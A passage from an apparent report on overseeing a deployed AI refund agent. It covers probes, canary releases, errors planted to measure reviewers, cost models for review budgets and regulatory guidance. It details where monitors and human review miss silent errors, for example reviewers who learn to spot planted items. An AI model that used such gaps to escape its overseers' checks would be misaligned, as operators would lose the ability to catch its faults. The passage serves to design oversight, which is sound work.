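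If a change affects 0.5 percent of orders, a set of 20 probes has only a 10 percent chance of including an affected order. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 600 probes. Looking up 600 orders takes little effort, but someone has to establish the 600 right answers, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers' existing work can supply these answers with less extra effort. If reviewers open the payment record for ten refunds a day, they verify ten prices a day, and 600 within two months.

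The shop can also improve on a random choice of orders by including voucher orders, to cover variant A, and orders from each app version and payment method. Some should be recent, because a change may affect only orders placed after it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving agents tasks they can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. The shop could give the refund agent an order number that doesn't exist, to check that it reports the missing order instead of paying a refund when it gets an empty answer.

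Correct answers also go out of date. The correct refund for the coat is $85 today, but it becomes zero once the customer has been refunded or the return period has ended. If 1 percent of the stored answers expire each week, a set of 20 produces a false alarm about every five weeks, and a set of 600 produces six a week. The shop can avoid most of these false alarms by storing the price paid, which shouldn't change, instead of the refund due, which depends on policy and later events. When a probe fails, someone should check the payment record before changing the stored answer. Software that automatically replaces the stored answer with the tool's latest one would erase the evidence of a silent change.

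Probes should normally stop at the lookup. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company introduces new software, warns that artificial requests to a billing system could lead to real charges on customers' cards. Avoiding the dangerous steps makes the test safe but leaves those steps untested. The chapter also notes that artificial requests don't reproduce the varied states of a live system well, such as the contents of a cache of recent answers. A probe that the shop repeats every hour might get yesterday's price from the cache while customers' orders get the new one, which is another reason to rotate the orders used as probes.

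### Staged releases

Google defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. A small part of the traffic goes to the new version (the canary), while the rest stays on the old version (the control). Software compares the two on a few measures, such as the share of failed requests and the response time. If the canary does much worse, the operator restores the old version; otherwise, the canary's share of traffic can grow in stages.

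In Google's example, a new version receives 5 percent of the traffic and fails on 20 percent of its requests. The overall error rate is only 1 percent, which an operator could mistake for ordinary noise, but the fault becomes obvious once the software counts errors separately for each version. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the documentation for a release tool that Netflix and Google built, warns that mismatched labels can mean the software isn't actually comparing the two versions.

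A staged release mainly limits the damage a fault does before someone finds it. Suppose the shop releases a new version of its agent that gets an extra 5 percent of refunds wrong. If the new version handles 100 refunds a day and reviewers spend all 40 daily reviews on those, they still need about two weeks to notice the higher flag rate. But the agent makes about 70 extra wrong refunds in that time, instead of the 1,350 it would make in a full release. The drawback is that nobody reviews the other 1,900 refunds a day during the test.

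Google advises against comparing a service before and after a change, because time is one of the biggest sources of variation. For a Monday release, for instance, this would mean comparing business-day behaviour with weekend behaviour. Running the old version (the control) and the new version (the canary) at the same time removes this problem. A holiday sale affects both versions, so it doesn't cause a false alarm as it can with a drift monitor.

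The same feature keeps staged releases from detecting most silent upstream changes. As with the Amazon warehouse agent, both versions read the same altered data, so the difference between them stays at zero. Google notes that canary and control can change together, and recommends using absolute measures too. For the refund shop, those would be the probes and the reviewers' flag rate.

A comparison can reveal an upstream change only if the shop keeps its control on the old version of the tool. The supplier therefore has to run both versions and let customers pin one, which keeps them on it until they choose to move. The shop could then send a copy of every lookup to the new version, record any differences and discard the new version's answers, a technique that Google calls teeing. Because both versions look up the same order, the price difference between socks and coats cancels out. For variant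 B, 59 orders would give a 95 percent chance of at least one mismatch. Comparing the mean prices of separate groups would instead take about 380,000 canary orders, or more than ten years at 100 a day. Google cautions that teeing is often more complicated to set up, and that shared components such as caches can distort the results.

Pinning doesn't help if the data behind the tool change or if, as with the MCP servers, different software has the same version number. The shop then has no old version to compare with and has to use a probe's stored answer as the control.

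A supplier's staged release can also reach the shop as a silent change. Suppose the supplier moves 5 percent of requests to a version that returns list prices. The supplier's software would probably compare failures and response times, so a wrong price in the right format would pass. If the supplier assigns each request at random, repeating the same 20 probes helps, because each repeat has a new 5 percent chance of reaching the faulty version. If it assigns requests by order or customer, the shop again needs probes that use different orders.

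The method has a good record for an organisation's own changes. Google writes that releases of programs or settings trigger a majority of its incidents. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Chamley of Google Cloud. This is a user's estimate in a supplier's announcement, but it is plausible for a company that releases software often.

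### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors measure the catch rate, which was an assumption in the earlier calculations. If the shop plants 50 wrong refunds and reviewers flag 20, the estimate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 28 to 54 percent. If a change affects 5 percent of refunds, reviewers would then need between 2.7 and 5.3 days to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one wrong refund. That range seems precise enough for planning, and the 50 reviews take two and a half hours. Narrowing the confidence interval to between 33 and 47 percent would take 200 planted errors.

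The result also helps the shop interpret a lack of reported errors. Suppose reviewers check 1,200 refunds in a month and never record a missing voucher discount. If they caught every such error, the shop could be 95 percent confident that the fault affected less than 0.25 percent of refunds. If they caught only 40 percent of them, the limit would be about 0.6 percent, and if they caught 28 percent, it would be about 0.9 percent.

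The shop should count missing discounts and inflated prices separately, because a single average can hide large differences between kinds of error, as the 39 percent from Dissanayake and colleagues did. Reviewers who see only the lookup result might catch half of the missing discounts and none of the inflated prices.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government published in August, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose making this a routine measurement. To address "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more work than people can properly check, they recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking a "seeded-error detection rate", along with queue age, approvals per hour and time spent on each case. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

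Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past cases. Experts first judge each case with enough time and resources, and the organisation then compares their verdicts with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. This would show how many errors reviewers miss because of their workload. Reid and colleagues don't report a trial of the idea or say what detection rate would be acceptable.

This kind of measurement can reveal a serious decline, but not quickly. If the shop plants two errors a day and the catch rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, it needs about 33 planted errors, or more than two weeks, to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. This assumes the same 5 percent false-alarm rate as the test of the flag rate.

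### Threat images in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted errors for many years. In a system called threat image projection, software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the security officer whether they found it. European rules require officers who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

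In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers at a European airport rated 600 of these images. They judged 34 percent unrealistic, either because the object was in an impossible position or because no attacker would have put it there. They judged 65 percent unrealistic when the object was among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it was inside a bag.

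Officers at this airport detected 88 percent of the inserted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how well officers would detect real ones, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. If officers caught all of the 34 percent of images that were unrealistic, they caught (88 − 34)/66 = 82 percent of the others, so the overstatement from this source is at most six percentage points. It could be much larger for the refund shop. If a third of the shop's planted errors looked fake and reviewers caught all of those, a measured detection rate of 40 percent would mean reviewers caught only about 10 percent of the rest.

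The images still appear useful for comparing officers, since officers who do better on them also do better on a certification test. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend placing more threats inside cluttered bags, but keeping some among loose items so that officers don't stop checking trays. They also describe systems that use whole pictures prepared in advance, which someone can check for realism.

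Planting errors achieves little if nobody collects the results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that some airports had failed to report required data on officers' detection of prohibited items between 2009 and 2014. In a separate programme, role players tried to get past security, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) judged its own pass rates from those tests unreliable. GAO also found that airports hadn't submitted complete threat-image results to the national database, which limited the use of those results in training. TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

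### Whether planting keeps reviewers attentive

Planted errors may also raise the catch rate, because reviewers who expect errors look harder. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat images, compared with those that hadn't. Officers there also found the work more engaging. But the US performance data are classified, so the public evidence is limited.

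Their own experiments had students search for rare letters on a screen. In one, 81 students did 150 ordinary searches with and without 50 additional planted targets. Planting raised detection from 70.5 to 78.9 percent for the letter that appeared in most of the planted searches. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared among the planted targets.

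Eye tracking suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. Refund reviewers who keep finding planted voucher errors may also look at vouchers first, which wouldn't help them catch errors in the price field. The shop should therefore plant several kinds of error and tell reviewers the correct answer each time. In the experiment with 81 students, detection of the rarely planted letter improved only when students received such feedback. Even with these measures, a silent change may produce a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

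Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, approach attention as a matter of pay. They study people who correct an AI system's output and who can save effort by accepting everything. In a simple version of their model, a person who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, corrects a wrong output with probability e, and the effort costs them e²/2. If the system is wrong with probability p and the company pays R for each correct output, extra effort earns the person pR, so they choose

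e = pR

To get an effort of 0.4 when 3 percent of outputs are wrong, R has to be 13.3, and the company pays it on nearly every item. If the system improves until only 0.3 percent are wrong, R has to be 133. Yin and colleagues prove that under every payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

Their solution is to plant errors, which they call sentinel tasks, in a share ρ of the items and pay a bonus b for each one corrected. The person then chooses

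e = ρb

which doesn't depend on p. With 5 percent planted and a bonus of 8, the effort is again 0.4, and the average payment is 0.05 × 8 × 0.4 = 0.16 per item, however accurate the system becomes. A bonus for each confirmed correction of a real error would cost the same on average in this example, but the bonuses would become rarer and larger as the system improved.

The result depends on people not recognising the planted items. Suppose they learn to spot most of them, so that an ordinary-looking item has only a 1 percent chance of being planted. Their effort on such items falls to 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. They would then catch only 8 percent of real errors while still doing very well on the planted ones, so the shop's measured catch rate would be far higher than its real one.

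The evidence for sentinel tasks comes from proofs and simulations, with no live reviewers. Sentinel tasks saved 70 to 80 percent of a labelling budget in the simulations, but the simulated workers behaved as the model assumes. Salaried refund reviewers may work carefully for reasons other than a bonus. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why people are tempted to stop checking a very reliable agent.

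### Planting errors safely

The best planted errors are real mistakes, which are hard to recognise as planted. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing outputs that the AI system got wrong and people later corrected. Altering correct outputs is easier to do in large numbers but harder to do well. If the shop adds 50 cents to a refund, a careful reviewer may reasonably let it pass, but if it adds $500, even a careless one will object.

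Past mistakes don't cover faults that haven't happened yet, so the shop could plant some. To imitate variant B, it could copy an old order, raise the price in the lookup result by 10 percent and let the agent write its own proposal. Reviewers would see the same altered lookup result as the agent, as they would after a real change. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar test for whole systems, in which engineers introduce contradictory tool results or corrupted outputs and record whether the system stops the fault from spreading or makes it worse. If the shop also ran its schema check and drift monitor on the altered orders, it could directly compare how well they and the reviewers detect the change.

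A planted refund must never reach a customer. Reviewers who catch 40 percent of planted errors will approve 30 of every 50, so the shop can't rely on them to stop the payment. The payment system needs its own list of planted refunds, hidden from reviewers, and should block every payment on it. A company that plants faults in a coding agent's work should do so in a separate copy of the code, since other programmers may build on an approved change within minutes.

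The shop also has to remove planted errors from its statistics. If reviewers normally flag 3 percent of 40 refunds and also catch 40 percent of two planted ones, they flag 4.8 percent of all 42. The shop's control chart is meant to detect a rise of almost exactly that size, so leaving the planted errors in could set off a false alarm. Planted errors that reviewers approve shouldn't enter the agent's training data either.

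Finally, reviewers may resent the tests. Mitchell and colleagues support planted errors and suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But they warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge individual performance. One reviewer usually sees too few planted errors to support such a judgment. If someone catches 7 of 17, the 95 percent interval for their detection rate runs from 22 to 64 percent. Results for the whole team are more precise and less threatening.

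Mitchell and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. A reviewer under pressure to catch planted errors can catch more of them by flagging far more refunds, right or wrong. The shop would notice this if it also added refunds it knows are correct to the queue and counted how many of them the reviewers flag.

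## Dividing an oversight budget

The refund shop has to put a price on detection delays and false alarms to choose between more reviewers and more software. Factories have faced the same problem with control charts since the 1950s, and their method applies here with little change.

### A cost model with four terms

The shop's average daily cost is

C = cn + a + kF + λHD

- cn is the cost of reviews, where c is the price of one review and n is the number per day.
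- a is the daily cost of running automated checks.
- kF is the cost of false alarms, where F is the number per day and k is the price of investigating one.
- λHD is the loss from silent changes, where λ is the number of harmful changes per day, H is the harm each does per day and D is the detection delay in days.

Acheson Duncan introduced this kind of calculation in 1956, in *The Economic Design of X̄-Charts Used to Maintain Current Control of a Process*. He used it to choose how many items to sample, how often, and how far a result may stray before someone looks for a cause. He assumed that production continues during the search, as refunds would here. He left out the cost of repairs, which makes sense in this case because the shop has to fix the fault however it learns of it.

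Montgomery, Heikes and Mance (1975), in *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts*, adapted the approach to counts of defective items, which are much like counts of flagged refunds. Their model allows for several kinds of deterioration instead of one, which the shop also needs because it doesn't know which change will come next.

The formulas are less reliable for charts that accumulate evidence, such as the CUSUM. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) showed that a widely used formula from 1986 is wrong for such charts. In tests on a related type of chart, the formula misstated the average cost by up to 20 percent, so the paper suggests simulation instead. For the shop, an error of that size would matter less than not knowing how often its tools change.

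### More reviews or an invoice comparison

Suppose a review costs $2 (three minutes of work at $40 an hour) and each wrong refund costs the shop $20 on average. A change that affects 5 percent of refunds then costs the shop $2,000 a day.

Noticing the higher flag rate takes 540 reviews, or 13.5 days at 40 reviews a day. Doubling the sample to 80 reviews a day costs another $80 a day and cuts the wait to 6.75 days, which saves $13,500 per incident. The extra reviews therefore save more than they cost if such changes happen more often than about once every 170 days.

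The same figures give the best number of reviews. If detection takes N reviews, the delay is N/n, and the total of cn + λHN/n is smallest at

n = √(λHN/c)

This is about 38 reviews a day if one such change happens each year, almost exactly what the shop does now, and 133 if one happens each month. The shop's estimate of λ can be rough, because the best n grows only with the square root of λ. If the shop misjudges the frequency by a factor of four, it does half or twice the ideal number of reviews, and its combined cost of reviews and losses is 25 percent higher than necessary.

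Before paying for more reviews, the shop should have its reviewers tag each flag with a cause. In variant A, where the discount field comes back blank, tags cut the average delay to about two and a half days. That saves about $22,000 per incident and costs almost nothing.

Suppose software compares each refund with the invoice stored at the time of purchase, at an assumed cost of $10 a day. If this comparison can detect the change, the incident ends within a day, which saves $25,000 compared with the sample of 40. The software would pay for itself if it caught one such change every seven years.

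The ranking depends on how large the change is and how easily reviewers see it. The table shows the savings per incident relative to 40 reviews a day, again with a 3 percent baseline and $20 per wrong refund.

| Affected share | Catch rate | Wait at 40 reviews a day | Saved by 80 reviews a day | Saved by the invoice comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 0.4 days | $1,600 | nothing |
| 20% | 40% | 1.2 days | $4,600 | $1,200 |
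| 5% | 75% | 4.3 days | $4,300 | $6,600 |
| 5% | 40% | 13.5 days | $13,500 | $25,000 |
| 1% | 40% | about 10 months | $58,500 | $117,000 |
| 5% | 0% | no detection | nothing | nearly the whole loss |

Extra reviews save more than the comparison only if 40 reviews a day would reveal the change in less than two days. This happens in the two rows where the change affects 20 percent of refunds. Even then, the comparison saves twice as much per dollar at a 40 percent catch rate. In the top row, reviewers find the fault before the comparison does, but only because the calculation assumes the software takes a full day to find it.

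A comparison run before each payment would be even faster. The savings in the 1 percent row are upper limits, because an audit or a new release of the agent would probably end the incident within ten months.

The value of an invoice comparison depends more on the share of changes it covers than on the size of the change or the catch rate. It doesn't help with a change that leaves the amounts correct. But it costs so little that it can cover only 7 percent of changes and still save as much per dollar as doubling the reviews, in the 5 percent example with a 40 percent catch rate. It also makes extra reviews less valuable. If the comparison covers 80 percent of changes, doubling the review sample pays for itself only if changes come more often than about every 34 days, compared with every 170 days without the comparison.

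False alarms could weaken the case for the comparison. If 1 percent of refunds differ from the invoice for a good reason, such as a partial return, the shop gets 20 false alarms a day. Investigating them at five minutes each would cost $67 a day, far more than the software. The comparison would then need to catch one change about every 11 months to pay for itself, which is still better than doubling the reviews.

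### How much review a reliability target requires

In the cost model, reviews only detect changes, but reviewers also correct the errors they find. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of this corrective review an agent needs. Its method, READY, finds the cheapest review policy with which an agent and its reviewers together reach a chosen level of reliability.

They tested it on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and states its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. The reliability of the whole system is

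R = ca + (1 − c)h

where c is here the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right verdict. Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the lower end of its 95 percent confidence bound reached the target.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To pass at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. At the refund agent's volume and $2 a review, the difference would be $384 a day, so an operator shouldn't choose an agent on accuracy alone.

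The exact percentages depend partly on which thresholds each agent's confidence levels allow. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and passed only by sending every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax-M3, despite equal accuracy and a better confidence signal, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

A bigger weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed h was 90 percent instead of measuring it. They calculate that GPT-5.4 would still pass with h as low as 80.5 percent, and Sonnet 5 with h as low as 67.7 percent. If reviewers corrected 40 percent of the wrong verdicts they saw and left the right ones alone, and each agent was equally accurate on both halves of the cases, h would be about 79 percent for GPT-5.4 and 67 percent for Sonnet 5, so both would narrowly fail.

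READY also doesn't replace a random sample for detecting silent changes, because an agent will probably be confident in a refund based on a wrong but believable price. Chatrath and colleagues require retesting after any material change to the agent's tools or environment, but a silent change wouldn't prompt it.

### An order of spending

A reasonable rule of thumb is to spend first on cheap checks of every input, then on probes, and then on human review of a steady random sample that grows after an alarm and includes some planted errors. Most teams in the surveys already use human evaluation, so they usually have to decide what to add to it.

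To test the rule, suppose that three silent changes happen in a year and that each affects 5 percent of refunds:

- In variant A, the discount field comes back blank, and reviewers catch 40 percent of the errors.
- In variant B, the price field shows the list price, and reviewers who see only the lookup result catch nothing. A yearly audit ends the incident after six months on average.
- In a new variant C, the lookup tool marks some final-sale items as returnable. The amounts match the invoice, so the comparison misses the change, but reviewers who know the shop's policy catch 40 percent of the errors.

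The table gives the costs for the year, without false alarms.

| Plan | Reviews and software | Loss from A | Loss from B | Loss from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 reviews a day | $29,200 | $27,000 | $365,000 | $27,000 | $448,200 |
| 80 reviews a day | $58,400 | $13,500 | $365,000 | $13,500 | $450,400 |
| 40 reviews and invoice comparison | $32,850 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $27,000 | $63,850 |
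| 20 reviews and invoice comparison | $18,250 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $54,000 | $76,250 |

The comparison is the best thing to fund first. Most of its advantage comes from variant B, which reviewers can't see, but the four plans rank the same without that column. The last row is just as important because it shows that halving the reviews loses more than it gains, even when the software works perfectly.

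Evidence from agents' failures also supports checks against an independent source. Wang and colleagues judged which controls could have addressed the errors in 95 failed runs. Rechecking the agent's beliefs against its environment and having an independent judge read the evidence the agent had ignored were among the controls that covered most cases. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs.

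Probes should come second in the budget if the shop's only cheap check is a schema check, because they can reveal variant B, which a schema check can't detect. If the shop already compares every refund with its invoice, probes of the price field add little, and the shop should instead probe fields the comparison doesn't cover, such as whether an item is returnable. It should also send the comparison a deliberately wrong refund every day, because otherwise it can't tell whether the check has found nothing or stopped running.

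Dolin and colleagues recommend a similar order for clinical AI. Hospitals would first test whether the data have shifted, and only if they have would they pay for the correct labels needed to test whether the model has become worse. This saves money when labels are expensive, but if the first test misses a change, nobody collects the labels that would reveal it. Labeling a steady random sample guards against this.

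The sample should grow after an alarm, as with input-triggered review, but only up to a limit. Raising it from 40 to 540 reviews for one day costs an extra $1,000. If the alarm is real and comes at the start of an incident, those reviews have an 80 percent chance of revealing the change and saving about $25,000. The increase therefore pays for itself if at least one alarm in 20 is real. If the flag rate is normal, the shop should return to 40 reviews. Without this rule, a holiday sale could keep the shop at full review, which costs $4,000 a day.

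The shop can also increase its normal sample when it expects more changes, for example while a supplier is moving to new servers. *Determining the most appropriate sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) uses Duncan's model to change the interval between samples as disturbances become more or less frequent. By the square-root formula, the shop should double its reviews if it expects four times as many changes.

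Reviewing 50 planted errors costs only $100, plus the work of preparing them, and shows whether the catch rate is closer to 40 percent or to zero. If reviewers catch none of the inflated prices, the shop should let them see the payment record before paying for more reviews.

### The case against cutting review

Once the software works, managers may want to cut the review sample. Going from 40 to 20 reviews saves $40 a day, but it adds $27,000 to the cost of each change like variant C. The cut therefore saves money only if such changes happen less than about once every 675 days. The shop can't use its alarms to estimate how often they happen, because nobody has written automated checks for them.

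Correcting errors is a weaker reason to review a random sample. If reviewers correctly flag 3 percent of 40 refunds a day before payment, they save about $24, while the reviews cost $80. Corrections alone would cover that cost only if the average error cost more than about $67. The shop therefore has good reason to review expensive refunds more often, as long as it keeps a separate random sample.

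Review also makes someone responsible for the agent's decisions. Software can hold a payment, but a person has to decide whether to suspend the agent, contact the supplier or repay customers. If reviewers have no authority to do these things, the shop can blame them for what they approved but gains little control.

The value of maintaining reviewers' skills is harder to estimate, but the plan to go from 40 to 540 reviews after an alarm depends on the shop having people who can do them. If three reviewers share five refunds a day, they will get little practice in recognising unusual ones.

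None of this justifies reviews that can't reveal the relevant errors. The best argument for keeping people involved is that they can notice problems nobody predicted, but they can do so only with independent evidence and enough time.

### Official guidance

The most relevant official guidance doesn't set a review rate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It lists as open questions how often to monitor and how to balance automated with human-validated monitoring. The report is a useful list of problems, including the cost of human reviewers and the difficulty of detecting drift, but an operator can't derive a budget from it.

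The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit decisions. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these organisations to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months. It does not specify a sample size or review rate.

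The duty to ensure that input data are relevant and representative applies only to data the organisation controls, so it doesn't cover most upstream data, though the general duty to monitor the system still applies. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If a change affects 1 percent of refunds and takes ten months to detect through the flag rate, a shop that keeps logs for only six months would no longer have those from when the change began.

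These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, the date for high-risk systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay may not cover every monitoring duty. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes it as covering most of the obligations in one chapter, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists obligations on post-market monitoring and incident reporting as in force since August 2, 2026.

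More specific advice may follow, because the amended Act requires the Commission to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Until then, operators have to choose their own numbers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests reading 20 failures of different kinds after a material change, but calls this a personal starting point and notes that the literature offers no universal values for such settings. Twenty random reviews would have only a 33 percent chance of catching a refund affected by the 5 percent change. Reading recorded failures might not help, because the shop's records would show a silently wrong refund as a success.
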